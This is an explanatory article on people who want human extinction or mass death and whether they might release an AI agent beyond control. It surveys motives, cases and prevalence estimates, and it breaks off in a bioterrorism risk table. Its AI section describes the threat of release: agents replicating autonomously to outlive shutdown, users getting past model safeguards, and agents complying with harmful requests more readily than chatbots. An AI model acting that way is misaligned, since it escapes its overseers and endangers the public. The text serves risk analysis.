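# Omnicidal and misanthropic actors as potential releasers of destructive AI agents

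## What is an omnicidal actor, and what would it mean to release an AI agent?

Omnicide means the killing of all, or almost all, human beings. An omnicidal actor is a person or group that wants every human being dead. A misanthropic actor hates humanity and wants mass harm, though not necessarily extinction. People of both kinds exist, and a few have acted on their wishes, but none has come close to ending the species. They now have access to new technology, including AI agents, which are AI models that can pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Some researchers worry that someone who wants mass death might start an agent on a destructive goal and then deliberately give up control of it.

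### The agent and the tool

Research on threats to human survival long concentrated on technologies, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued that this was only half of the subject, because a destructive tool is dangerous only if someone would use it, on purpose or by mistake. Torres defines a tool as any technology that could serve somebody's ends, and an agent as any entity, biological or not, that can choose its own actions. Agential risk is the danger that comes from who would use a destructive technology and why, as distinct from the technology itself.

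Torres illustrates the point with two imaginary worlds. World X has many technologies that could wipe out its dominant species, but the members of that species are peaceful and almost never resort to violence. World Y has only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warlike. We would expect Y to destroy itself first because of its inhabitants, even though X would look more dangerous if we counted only the technologies.

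The example works because everyone in each world has the same temperament. On Earth temperaments vary, and the average matters little if one person can do all the damage. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, note that among roughly eight billion people at least a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate the rest. They argue that motives are still worth studying, because a person acting alone would find it much harder than a group to do harm on such a scale, and a group usually needs members who share the wish. Ideologies that could persuade several people to seek universal death are far scarcer than individuals who arrive at the idea by themselves. The need for accomplices has therefore held back lone individuals, and the danger they pose depends a good deal on whether some new technology removes that need.

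To separate what people want from what they could manage, Torres imagines that every person on Earth has a "doomsday button" that would end humanity, and asks who would press it. A person who wants extinction, Torres reasons, must place no value on surviving the event and must want everybody else to die too. Torres calls this combination "true omnicide". It excludes states, whose rulers want to go on ruling, and most terrorists. Al-Qaeda wanted to change humanity rather than end it, and even a suicide bomber typically dies so that a people or a cause may survive. The thought experiment greatly shortens the list of suspects, but it assumes that the act takes no effort and is certain to succeed. It therefore cannot show how many of those who would press a button would also spend years building one.

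The button can also be used to compare malice with accident. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines that 500 people in a population of ten billion have access to such a button, and that each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that nobody presses it is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7 per cent, so the chance of disaster within the decade is above 99 per cent. In general, if *n* people each independently have a chance *p* of pressing, the chance of at least one press is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

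That formula applies to deliberate acts as well as accidents. For 500 people who want the outcome, *p* covers the will to act, the competence and the luck. If *p* were one in ten thousand per decade, those 500 people would produce a risk of about 5 per cent over the decade. Both results depend entirely on invented inputs, but they show why a small number of willing people can matter a great deal when the tool is easy to use, and hardly at all when it is not.

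### Extinction, collapse and mass death

People who talk about "destroying the world" may mean any of three things, and the differences affect which tools would attract them. An omnicidal actor wants extinction. Others want civilisation to collapse and would accept, or even prefer, that people survive it. Ted Kaczynski, the American mail bomber called the Unabomber, belongs here: Kaczynski wanted an end to industrial society and did not seek the end of the species. Others again want mass death, of an enemy or of whoever is nearest, with no plan for humanity as a whole. Torres (2016), in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, observed that far more actors might set off a global catastrophe than would want extinction or permanent collapse. (Torres has since divided the aims more finely.)

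Some cases are borderline. RISE, a radical environmental group that Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss, hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small, enlightened remnant. That counts as omnicide on the looser definition, "all or almost all", but its members would not have pressed Torres's button, because they meant to survive. They would also have had no use for a weapon that left the planet uninhabitable. Torres argues more generally that different actors would choose different tools. Someone who wants to end all suffering by ending all life would look for a method with all-or-nothing effects, while someone like Kaczynski would look for one that wrecks the economy but leaves the biosphere alone.

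Scholars of terrorism call the extreme end of this range existential terrorism, meaning violence by a non-state actor that could end humanity or collapse civilisation worldwide. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a terrorist nuclear explosion in New York would be a catastrophe but would not be existential, except perhaps through a long chain of consequences. They judge the likelihood of existential terrorism to be extremely low in the near to medium term, because terrorists' ambitions have so far vastly exceeded their capabilities.

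Three other labels describe people who may or may not have omnicidal intent. An apocalyptic group expects the present world to end and may believe that it must bring the end about. Groups that merely wait for the end pose little danger to others. A lone actor plans and carries out an attack without belonging to an organisation that directs it, and most lone actors have targets narrower than all of humanity. Nihilistic violent extremism is the FBI's category for violence driven by hatred of society at large and a wish to see it collapse. A nihilistic extremist may want that collapse or may simply want bloodshed.

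An actor's intent can also differ from the outcome. Torres distinguishes "terror", which is intentional harm, from "error", which is unintentional, and adds that one can turn into the other. A cult might accidentally let a pathogen escape before the day it had planned, or a state might start a war that it expected to survive. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort hypothetical AI catastrophes by whether anyone intended to kill. They count a catastrophe as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people and nearly everyone died, whereas Torres would class the same event partly as error. The second classification is more useful for identifying who might start such a catastrophe, because it includes the much larger number of people who want many deaths and might cause more than they wanted.

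### AI agents, open weights and safeguards

The word "agent" has so far meant somebody who chooses, but in computing it has a narrower sense. A language model on its own only produces text in response to text, such as an answer to a typed question. To make an AI agent, a developer connects the model to tools such as a web browser and a command line (a window for typing instructions directly to a computer), and adds a program that runs the model in a loop. The model receives a goal and produces an instruction, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the model produces the next instruction. The loop runs until the model signals that the task is finished or somebody stops it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent by its ability to pursue goals in this way "with little to no human oversight". As of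 late 2026, such agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

What a person can do with an agent depends partly on who holds the underlying model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some companies keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. Others publish them, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Publication helps researchers and people who could never afford to train a model. It is also irreversible because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, a website can take a model down but nobody can retrieve the copies already made.

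Safeguards make a model refuse harmful requests or expose the people who make them. Training teaches the model to decline such requests, filters check its inputs and outputs, and account monitoring lets a company notice suspicious patterns across many conversations, close the account and, if necessary, call the police. Company-run models can have all three, though Bengio and colleagues report that determined users still get round them at a high rate. An open-weight model runs on the user's own computer, which largely removes the monitoring, and a user with some skill can undo the training.

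Safeguards also seem to work less well when a model can take actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several studies in which agents were often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models were as chatbots. A model's good behaviour in conversation is therefore weak evidence that it will behave well when it can run commands.

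### Advice, direction and release

People discussing AI and terrorism often fail to distinguish between three uses of AI that require very different things of the person involved. The example of a second-hand bookseller with a box of old atlases can illustrate all three.

With advice, the bookseller asks a chatbot what the atlases might be worth, then prices and sells them without further help. With direction, the bookseller tells an agent to list the atlases on several websites and answer enquiries, checks on it during the day, corrects a price, and shuts it down when the atlases are sold. With release, the bookseller gives an agent its own money and accounts, tells it to trade in atlases indefinitely, and throws away every password that could be used to stop it.

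These differences become important when the example is an attack instead of the atlases. Someone who takes advice still has to do the work, including any that depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't get from written instructions. Someone who directs an agent can hand over the work that happens on a computer, but must keep choosing, checking and correcting, and may leave traces the whole time. Someone who releases an agent gives it a goal and gets it started. After that, success depends on the agent's own abilities, and the person can't steer it or call it off.

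Releasing an AI agent means starting it on a goal and deliberately giving up control of it. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour, including by halting it, so a person who leaves an agent working overnight has not released it if they can still stop it in the morning. Someone else may still be able to stop a released agent, such as the owner of a rented server it runs on. To keep running after such a shutdown, it would need to be capable of autonomous replication, which means obtaining computers and money, copying itself and running without human help. One possible result of release is what researchers call loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

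Release therefore falls between two fields of expertise. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how intelligence analysts might detect an AI system that has escaped human control, excludes systems that human attackers direct. A released agent would begin as a problem for counter-terrorism, which looks for people, and then become a problem of detecting an AI outside human control. It also strains Torres's distinction between agents and tools. Torres partly anticipated this, arguing that a sufficiently advanced AI would be an agent in its own right, and that a person who deliberately made one hostile would also be an agential risk, though not the immediate cause of the harm.

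Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that one or a few genocidal humans could build a rogue AI if the recipe for one became generally accessible. Bengio and colleagues also mention people with motives other than malice, such as those who think humans ought to have less control over AI and those so attached to an AI system that they want to free it from restrictions. They say it is highly uncertain how common such motives are and whether people who hold them could direct a future system against human control.

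Three questions follow. How common are people who want humanity dead, or want mass death, and would act on it? How do they organise, given that needing accomplices has held them back and an agent might do some of the accomplices' work? And would releasing an agent suit them, given that they could no longer aim or stop it, and could instead get advice from an AI, direct an agent themselves or use older weapons?

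## Why would anyone want humanity dead?

People who say they want humanity to end usually give one of four reasons: that God or history requires it, that the Earth would be better off, that it would end suffering, or that they hate everyone. Several researchers have tried to list these people, but they disagree about whom to include.

### Motives and aims

Torres began in 2016 with five types of actor that might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe: superintelligent machines, "idiosyncratic" actors with private motives, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. The list is broad because Torres's definition of existential catastrophe also includes "stagnation", a permanent and severe loss of quality of life that people survive. Rogue states and most religious terrorists fail the doomsday-button test for extinction, which requires an actor to want everyone else dead and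 to accept dying too. Torres remarked that no notable group had yet combined a wish to die with a wish to kill everyone.

In December of that year Torres published a revised list, which left out states and added people who believe that reducing suffering is all that matters morally. Torres suggested that such people would become dangerous only once weapons able to destroy the world were widely available. A further survey, in 2018, covered real individuals and groups rather than types, including James Ellison, who led an American Christian militia; the Gaia Liberation Front, which called for human extinction for the sake of the planet; and Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine shooters.

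All these lists sort people by motive. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) adds a second classification, by aim: mass death, the collapse of civilisation, extinction, and setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war. Torres calls aim and motive largely independent, and the environmentalists are evidence for this. All were motivated by concern for nature, but Ted Kaczynski wanted to end industrial civilisation, the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola spoke of millions of deaths, and the Gaia Liberation Front wanted humanity extinct.

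Kallenborn and Ackerman identified three plausible ideologies that could lead a whole group to want humanity dead. "Cathartic utopianism" holds that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin. Extreme environmentalism holds that people must go so that the rest of nature can flourish. Strong negative utilitarianism holds that ending all human life would be a kindness because it would end human suffering. Plain hatred is not on the list because it isn't a doctrine that people can easily share. Kallenborn and Ackerman do include it among the motives of individuals, along with delusions of being commanded to end the world and private belief systems that make sense only to the person who holds them.

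### Purifying the world

Cathartic utopianism has produced the most organised violence of the three, but it is a poor motive for extinction because most believers expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild. Ellison, whose militia was called the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, thought that Christ would return after a race war between white Europeans and everyone else, and that starting the war would hasten his return. This plan involved mass killing, but it assumed that one side would win. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, also expected a remnant to survive the catastrophe.

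The Islamic State is easy to misclassify as omnicidal. In August 2016 Torres placed it among movements that had advocated "something along the lines of omnicide", because its followers expected a final battle at Dabiq, in northern Syria, followed by the Last Judgement. Four months later Torres used it as an example of a group that would have no use for a weapon that destroys everything, because it wants to rule the Middle East. The second reading is better, because in the prophecy the believers win the battle and it is God who judges the rest of humanity. Justin Meggitt, a scholar of religion, has also warned that groups like this one adjust their apocalyptic talk to suit recruitment and morale, so their prophecies are a poor guide to their plans.

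Heaven's Gate is also hard to classify as omnicidal. Thirty-nine members of this American sect killed themselves in March 1997, expecting to board a spacecraft that they believed was following a comet. Kallenborn and Ackerman list it next to Aum because both groups thought the present world was finished. Yet Heaven's Gate members harmed nobody outside the group. They wanted to leave the Earth before it was "recycled" and had no plan to bring that about themselves.

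Religious belief could lead to true omnicide. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that some believers accept that all physical life will end but trust that something immortal will remain, so they would not see universal death as a loss. In 2016, Torres predicted that climate change and species loss would produce more apocalyptic movements, partly because many scriptures already describe floods, famines and disease as signs of the end. That prediction concerns how many people will expect the end, and is little evidence of how many would try to cause it.

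### The Earth without people

Ecological misanthropy usually starts from deep ecology, the view that other living things have value regardless of their use to people. Taylor (1998), in *Religion violence and radical environmentalism*, describes a movement that combines this sense that all life is sacred with an expectation of impending collapse. These beliefs alone don't justify human extinction; that argument also requires the claim that people are a kind of infection.

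In its manifesto, which Kallenborn and Ackerman cite, the Gaia Liberation Front called humankind an "alien species" that must be removed from the planet. In an interview, a spokesperson identified only as G said that the Front supported voluntary efforts to end humanity but did not rule out involuntary ones, since even a worldwide refusal to have children would work too slowly. G would have welcomed the escape of a new virus, and objected to war mainly because it harmed other species and killed too few people. G estimated that a quarter of a million deaths would offset only one day's population growth. Asked why someone with these opinions did not commit suicide, G replied that the good of promoting extinction outweighed the harm of staying alive.

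The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT) made a similar calculation to G's. Its first newsletter, *These EXIT Times*, went to press in January 1991, during the Gulf War. In the editorial, Les Knight called killing deplorable and added that it would not even begin to reduce the population unless two million people died every week (Knight, 1991). G's figure comes to 1.75 million a week. Knight saw this as a second reason not to kill anyone, while G saw it as a reason to hope for something more efficient than war.

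The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT) asks people to stop having children and to live out their lives. Its slogan is "May we live long and die out" (Knight, 2000, *These EXIT Times, Special Earth First! Journal Edition*). VHEMT objects to coercion as well as killing. In a set of questions and answers, it rejected China's one-child policy because the policy was less than voluntary and because even one child was too many.

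The movement shows a gap in Torres's test. Its supporters sincerely want extinction, but they need not want anybody, themselves included, to die early. Torres came close to seeing this when discussing James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters near Washington in 2010 and demanded programmes that would persuade people to stop having babies. Torres guessed that Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised every human being. Somebody who pressed that button could still live to old age. A person has to accept their own death to want everyone killed at once, but not to want the species to end.

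Linkola, a Finn, is the reverse case. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote him as saying he would press a button that would kill millions of people, himself included. This meets the condition about one's own death but not the other, because millions are a small fraction of humanity. It falls under mass death, one of Torres's four aims.

Few people who share these writers' love of wild nature also share their conclusions. *Ecologist to Unabomber?*, a 1996 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, reported that radical environmentalists condemned and even shunned those who advocated violence, and tended to suspect them of being provocateurs paid by a company or the government. Activists who joined civil disobedience campaigns also received training in non-violence. A would-be killer would therefore have had trouble finding accomplices in such a movement.

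### Ending suffering

The third motive comes from moral philosophy, and its best-known statement was written by a critic. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper proposed that governments should aim for the least avoidable suffering for all rather than the greatest happiness. He was worried about rulers who would do terrible things to build a paradise. R. N. Smart, later a prominent scholar of religion, named the idea in a two-page note from 1958, *Negative Utilitarianism*. His counterexample was a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly.

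If the ruler does nothing, everyone now alive will still die eventually, and some will suffer first. If the ruler uses the weapon, no one will suffer. So if people's only duty is to minimize suffering, the ruler must use the weapon, however happy the lives it would end. Smart thought that we would "assuredly" call the act wicked, and concluded that the theory was wrong. Popper had other principles, including a ban on tyranny, which the "benevolent world-exploder" might violate. Smart answered that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, which the explosion would prevent.

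*From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World* (Tabatabaei, 2026) collects several practical replies to the claim that negative utilitarianism recommends ending all life. David Pearce, a British philosopher who defends the theory, holds that it would never recommend this because nobody could plan and carry it out without causing enormous distress. John Watkins pointed out that life might evolve and suffer again. Critics of Watkins answered that a few million years without suffering would still be an improvement.

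Watkins and Harry Acton also argued that reducing suffering is a different goal from eliminating it. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, R. N. Smart's brother, replied that this was like denying that zero is a number. His reply is fair against anyone whose only rule is to minimise suffering, but it has less force against Popper, who never held that view.

Knutsson (2019) argues that ordinary utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, is as vulnerable as negative utilitarianism to the objection that it could require killing everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that the people now alive and their descendants would have 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, a balance of 40. If someone could kill them all and replace them with other beings who would have 200 units of happiness and 150 of suffering, a balance of 50, ordinary utilitarianism would require the killing. Negative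 utilitarianism would forbid it, because suffering would rise from 60 to 150. If the possibility of requiring such killing refutes one theory, it ought to refute the other.

This argument defends negative utilitarianism well against its rival, but it does not change Smart's conclusion about the ruler. Knutsson's practical points matter more for the question of who might act. If all humans died, wild animals would still starve and fall ill, perhaps in greater numbers. Knutsson also considers someone who tries to cause extinction with an AI of human ability or beyond. Such an AI might spread into space and create vast numbers of beings that can suffer, which would be the worst result for a negative utilitarian. A careful negative utilitarian would therefore have strong reasons not to use one.

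Tabatabaei considers the practical replies inadequate because they leave the theory's logic intact. That is correct as philosophy, but the replies matter a good deal for judging the danger, since a person who believes them will not try to kill everyone. Some of them are weak because they depend on the technology available at the time. Pearce's reply, for instance, would fail against a method that was secret, quick and painless.

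Tabatabaei also argues that people do go from trying to reduce suffering to killing the sufferer, and gives as examples parents who have killed their children to spare them a terrible future, and the mass deaths at Jonestown in 1978. None of these people started from negative utilitarianism, so the examples show that people in despair can reason this way without learning it from philosophers. Tabatabaei would add a right to life to negative utilitarianism as a safeguard. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, rebuilds the theory on needs instead of pleasure and pain to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

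Antinatalists hold that it is wrong to have children, because life contains suffering and nobody can consent to being born. This view does not commit them to killing anyone. The philosopher David Benatar, a prominent defender of the position, distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing, and someone who already exists usually has an interest in continuing to live. The consent argument also counts against murder, since the victims have not agreed to die.

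Efilism drops much of this restraint. The name is "life" spelled backwards, and the Long Beach Post's *Efilism, the ideology behind the Palm Springs bombing, has been spread online* identifies its inventor as Gary Mosher, a New Jersey man who has promoted it in hundreds of YouTube videos. UnHerd (2023) explains that efilists extend the case against birth to animals. Animals can't be persuaded to stop breeding, so an efilist who wants all sentient life to end must want somebody to end it without consent. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* reports that efilists would press a "big red button" to erase the world, and quotes a leading advocate who thinks almost anything would be justifiable if it ended suffering. A related view, promortalism, holds that sentient beings would do best to die as soon as possible.

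At least one violent actor has explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism since 2023, when Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote that none had. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 left writings that cited both negative utilitarianism and promortalism, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Their stated goal was to sterilise the planet of "the disease of life".

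Moderators of online antinatalist forums immediately condemned the attack. One of them, quoted in Gizmodo's *Reddit Bans Fringe Anti-Humanity Group After Attack on Palm Springs IVF Clinic*, called the philosophy "explicitly one of non-violence" and left decisions about having children to each individual. Most antinatalists do seem to be non-violent. GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, gives a more mixed account of efilists, reporting that not all of them see themselves as violent but that some of their influencers have justified or urged violence.

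### Hatred of everyone

The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) reports that the bomber also had a more personal reason, which was anger at existing. Brian Levin, who founded a centre for the study of extremism, saw him as a suicidal and unstable young man who had seized on an obscure ideology to justify his own death. If Levin is right, the ideology better explains why the bomber chose his target than why he turned to violence.

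Other killers had no philosophical reason for wanting humanity dead. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold murdered twelve students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. In 2016, Torres asked what might have happened if the pair had extended their hatred of their schoolmates to the whole world. Harris, at least, already had, writing in his journals that he wanted to see the world burn and to kill mankind. The 2018 survey includes him for that reason.

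Harris's actions were consistent with what he wrote in his diary. He and his fellow attacker relied mainly on large bombs in the cafeteria, which failed. If the bombs had worked, they might have killed all 488 students in the room, including many whom neither boy had any quarrel with. Still, a teenager's diary is weak evidence of a settled aim, and Harris may have been writing partly for the audience he expected after his death. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes later school attackers whose misanthropy resembles his.

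Torres thought this category of private motives probably had the most potential members, which is plausible because grievances are common and don't require a doctrine. Some of the examples support the point only weakly. Marvin Heemeyer, a welder in Colorado, lost a long zoning dispute and in 2004 drove an armoured bulldozer through a series of buildings in his town. He was the only person who died. Torres asks what would happen if someone like this bore a grudge against civilisation as a whole, but Heemeyer's grudge was against particular people in one small town, and some residents believed he had taken care not to hurt anyone.

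Ordinary people also sometimes wish for a while that the world would end. *The desire to end the world*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes hating kindergarten so much that its writer dreamed of a nuclear war destroying it. The essay calls this generalised but suppressed aggression. Most children with such daydreams grow up without harming anybody, so the wish alone is weak evidence that someone is dangerous. Harris had the wish too, but he was also willing to die, spent about a year planning and then attacked people.

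### Satire, rhetoric and intent

One could fairly object that the scholarly lists treat jokes, provocations and murder plots as evidence of the same thing. Readers noticed this problem early. *Does anybody know these organisations... and are they serious* (Cline-James, 1998) preserves a mailing-list exchange about VHEMT and the Gaia Liberation Front. One participant thought that both seemed serious, but found their claims so extreme that they read more like black humour.

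The web address that circulated for the Front in that exchange appears to have belonged to the Church of Euthanasia. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church of Euthanasia*, Dada, the deliberately nonsensical art movement of the early twentieth century, inspired the church's protests. The same profile calls the Front "amorphous". None of the scholars who cite the Front attributes an attack to it or names a member. In 1989, *Earth First! Journal* printed an "urgent" appeal for research into a virus that would kill only humans. The appeal gave the species a scatological Latin name and included the worry that a less selective virus would be "just another technological fix". Kallenborn and Ackerman quote it as an example of extreme environmentalism, but it reads at least as much like a joke about environmentalists.

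Sincere statements can mislead too. Amanda Sukenick, a prominent efilist, has said that she would endorse ending all suffering by any means necessary if she knew that it would literally end. UnHerd reports that she has also had to "talk people off the ledge" of committing violence. These are compatible, because the first is an answer to a thought experiment in which success is certain, and the second is how she responded to people who proposed actual harm. Linkola's button was also imaginary. Counting such answers as intentions would greatly overstate the number of omnicidal actors, and counting forum members would overstate it even more. Truthdig put the number of efilists at perhaps a few hundred, while The Independent reports that the main efilist forum on Reddit had more than 12,000 members before its closure. Presumably many of them had come to argue or to look.

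Despite this objection, the talk can still do harm. Gizmodo reports that the Palm Springs bomber mentioned Mosher by name in his recorded manifesto. People who would never plant a bomb can give someone else reasons to do so, and that listener may ignore their caveats or take their jokes seriously.

The lists become much shorter if we count only those who both stated a destructive aim and acted on it. This excludes the Front, Linkola, Sukenick and VHEMT, as well as Heaven's Gate, which attacked nobody else, and Smart's world-exploder, which was only an example. Kaczynski, Aum, RISE and Lee remain. Kaczynski's target was civilisation. Aum wanted a war it would survive, and RISE's members also meant to survive. Lee took hostages to stop human births, although his demands were for television programmes.

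Harris and the Palm Springs bomber are the remaining cases in which the aim was extinction itself. Both said they wanted an end to human life, or to all life, and both were willing to die. Harris attacked a school and the bomber attacked a clinic, and neither had the means to go further.

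## How many people want this, and how many would act on it?

Nobody has measured how many people want every human being dead. In a few small surveys, roughly one person in fifteen said that human extinction would be good, but very few of these people are likely to be dangerous. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes three groups: people who tell a survey that a pandemic would be good, people who would press a button to cause one, and people who would start making one themselves. Surveys can identify only the first group. Researchers have to estimate the size of the other two mainly from past crimes, and so few crimes are relevant that two of Righetti's estimates differ by a factor of thirty.

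### What people say about extinction

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring directly how many people want human extinction, in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They asked people whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. In two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, 6.5 and 6.8 per cent said it would be good, as did 9.1 per cent of a Chinese sample of 143. Between 66 and 70 per cent of each sample said it would be bad, and the rest said neither.

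These percentages represent only 12, 17 and 13 people. Even if the sample were random, 12 out of 185 would mean that the true share could easily be anywhere between 4 and 11 per cent. The sample wasn't random, because the participants came from commercial online panels. Still, 6.5 per cent of the roughly 250 million adults in the United States would be about 16 million people, so it matters what the participants meant by their answers.

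They may have been picturing a catastrophe rather than a peaceful decline, since most participants, whatever their opinion, imagined one that involved great suffering and killed everyone. But they judged only an outcome, and supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who oppose killing, would presumably also answer "good".

Some of the answers may also be jokes or mistakes. Righetti warns that data on such rare beliefs probably contain many unserious responses. Suppose 3 per cent of participants didn't read the question and picked one of the three answers at random. One per cent of the sample would then wrongly appear to favour extinction, which would add 2.5 million people to an estimate for the United States. A survey can measure a common opinion fairly well despite such errors, but not one that perhaps a handful of people hold seriously.

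In an earlier and larger project, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, but asked only 183 of them, all American, the simple question of whether extinction would be bad. Of these, 78 per cent said it would be. The other 22 per cent did not necessarily favour extinction, because the only other answer offered was "not bad". When Coleman and colleagues added a neutral option, far more people chose it than chose "good".

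Most of the other participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. In the basic version, 83 per cent of the British participants and 88 per cent of the Americans ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Only 66 per cent of a group of Oxford students did. A student could give a different ranking without wanting humanity to die out, for example by preferring no catastrophe to either of the others but thinking a quick end for everyone better than a miserable life for the surviving fifth.

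Other researchers have asked about destruction instead of extinction. The political scientists Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux developed a questionnaire to measure what they call the "need for chaos", a wish to destroy the established order and start again. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026) tested a translation on 817 people. One statement in the questionnaire is "I get a kick when natural disasters strike in foreign countries". Another describes fantasising about a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again.

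Agreeing with that second statement doesn't make someone omnicidal. The fantasy includes survivors, as the plans of Aum Shinrikyo and RISE did, and it doesn't require anyone to cause the disaster. Few people agree strongly with the questionnaire as a whole. In the original English-language studies, the most common score on the seven-item version was the lowest possible one. Bertrams and Krispenz found that people with higher scores tended to be more psychopathic and more willing to use illegal or violent means in politics, so the questionnaire does seem to detect something relevant to violence. But it measures intentions rather than acts, and a score that combines several statements doesn't show how many people want most of humanity dead.

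The scores also change over time. When people took the original test twice, between five and a half weeks and ten months apart, their two scores correlated at only about 0.7. The researchers regard the need for chaos as a state of mind that rejection or loss of status can bring on, rather than a fixed trait. If so, the number of people who feel this way could rise or fall considerably within a few years.

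Far more people expect the end of the world than say they would welcome it. IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end* reports that 28.9 per cent of participants in an American survey expected it in their lifetime. The researchers recruited the 1,409 adults for their variety of religious backgrounds, according to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*.

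The questionnaire in that survey does contain a better indicator. According to UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now*, it measures five things, including whether people think the end will be good and how much influence they believe they have over it. People who think the end will be good and that they can bring it about would have something in common with the more dangerous apocalyptic groups, although even they might intend to influence it by praying.

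### From opinions to attacks

Crime figures show what people do, although very few crimes are meant to cause extinction. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (rosehadshar, 2022), a web forum post, calculates how often terrorist attacks of any kind occur. The Global Terrorism Database records an average of about 10,600 attacks a year between 2010 and 2019, or 1.45 a year per million people worldwide. In Western countries the rate was 0.3 per million.

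These are rates of attacks, and the number of attackers could be higher or lower, because one attack can involve a dozen people and one person can carry out several. The worldwide figure also includes places where, as rosehadshar points out, terrorism is hard to separate from guerrilla warfare, so the Western figure is a better guide to people living outside war zones.

 rosehadshar also worked out rates for people who had told pollsters that violence is sometimes justified. Among American Muslims who said this of suicide bombing in defence of Islam, the rate was 23 attacks a year per million people. Among Republicans who said it of political violence it was 0.21, and among Democrats 0.04. The pollsters asked different questions, so the groups are not strictly comparable. Even so, all of these people had endorsed violence in some form, and the rates differ more than 500-fold. Knowing that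 somebody approves of violence therefore tells us little about how likely an attack is.

Righetti made a similar comparison for three kinds of extremist. Each year, about one in 6,000 Americans with violent jihadist sympathies joined a foreign terrorist organisation. There was about one far-right attack or plot for every 22,000 Americans with violent far-right views. In Britain, there was one criminal charge for environmental civil disobedience for every 800 people who would condone rioting or damage to property. Killings and terrorist attacks were much rarer, at one a year for every 115,000 jihadist sympathisers, 650,000 far-right extremists and 4.5 million radical environmentalists.

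If the 16 million Americans who might call extinction good carried out attacks at the forum post's rates for people who endorse violence, there would be between one attack every eighteen months and several hundred a year. Known attacks are much rarer. The two attackers identified earlier as seeking extinction itself, Eric Harris and the Palm Springs bomber, were both American and struck 26 years apart. Calling extinction good must therefore be a much weaker sign of danger than endorsing violence.

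These two cases also allow a very rough estimate of how rare such attackers are. The United States has averaged about 310 million inhabitants since 1999, which makes nearly nine billion person-years (a person-year is one person living for one year). Two attackers in that time is about one per four billion person-years. The true rate is probably higher, since some attackers hide their motives, the police stop others, and scholars have surely missed a few.

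The forum post gives several reasons why omnicidal attacks must be far rarer than terrorism in general. Most terrorist groups have political goals, ideologies that favour extinction are rare, most terrorist attacks kill nobody, and causing many deaths may not be the main purpose of terrorism. These are good reasons, but we can't estimate a rate from them. If one terrorist attack in 10,000 had an omnicidal motive, there would be about one omnicidal attack a year worldwide, and if one in a million did, there would be about one a century.

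### A model of one kind of attack

Righetti does produce a number, for a narrower danger. The model covers attacks in which one person, or a group of up to five, makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The attackers need not want everyone dead. The model multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

*A* is the number of people with a given level of training and enough money. *L* is the share of them who could make the virus in a good laboratory, and *O* is the share of that group who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it, including the police. Some of the study's summary tables label *O* as the share who would be caught, but the calculations treat it as the share who succeed. *R* is the share who would try in a given year, *E* is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and *D* is the number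 of deaths if it does.

The table shows the main estimates for three groups. Where a cell has two figures, the second applies if AI gives people substantial help. The last column is the product of the others.

| Group | People (*A*) | Could make the virus (*L*) | Would overcome obstacles (*O*) | Would try each year (*R*) | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 65% | 0.3 per million | 0.006 → 0.012 |
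| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 per million | 0.002 → 0.034 |
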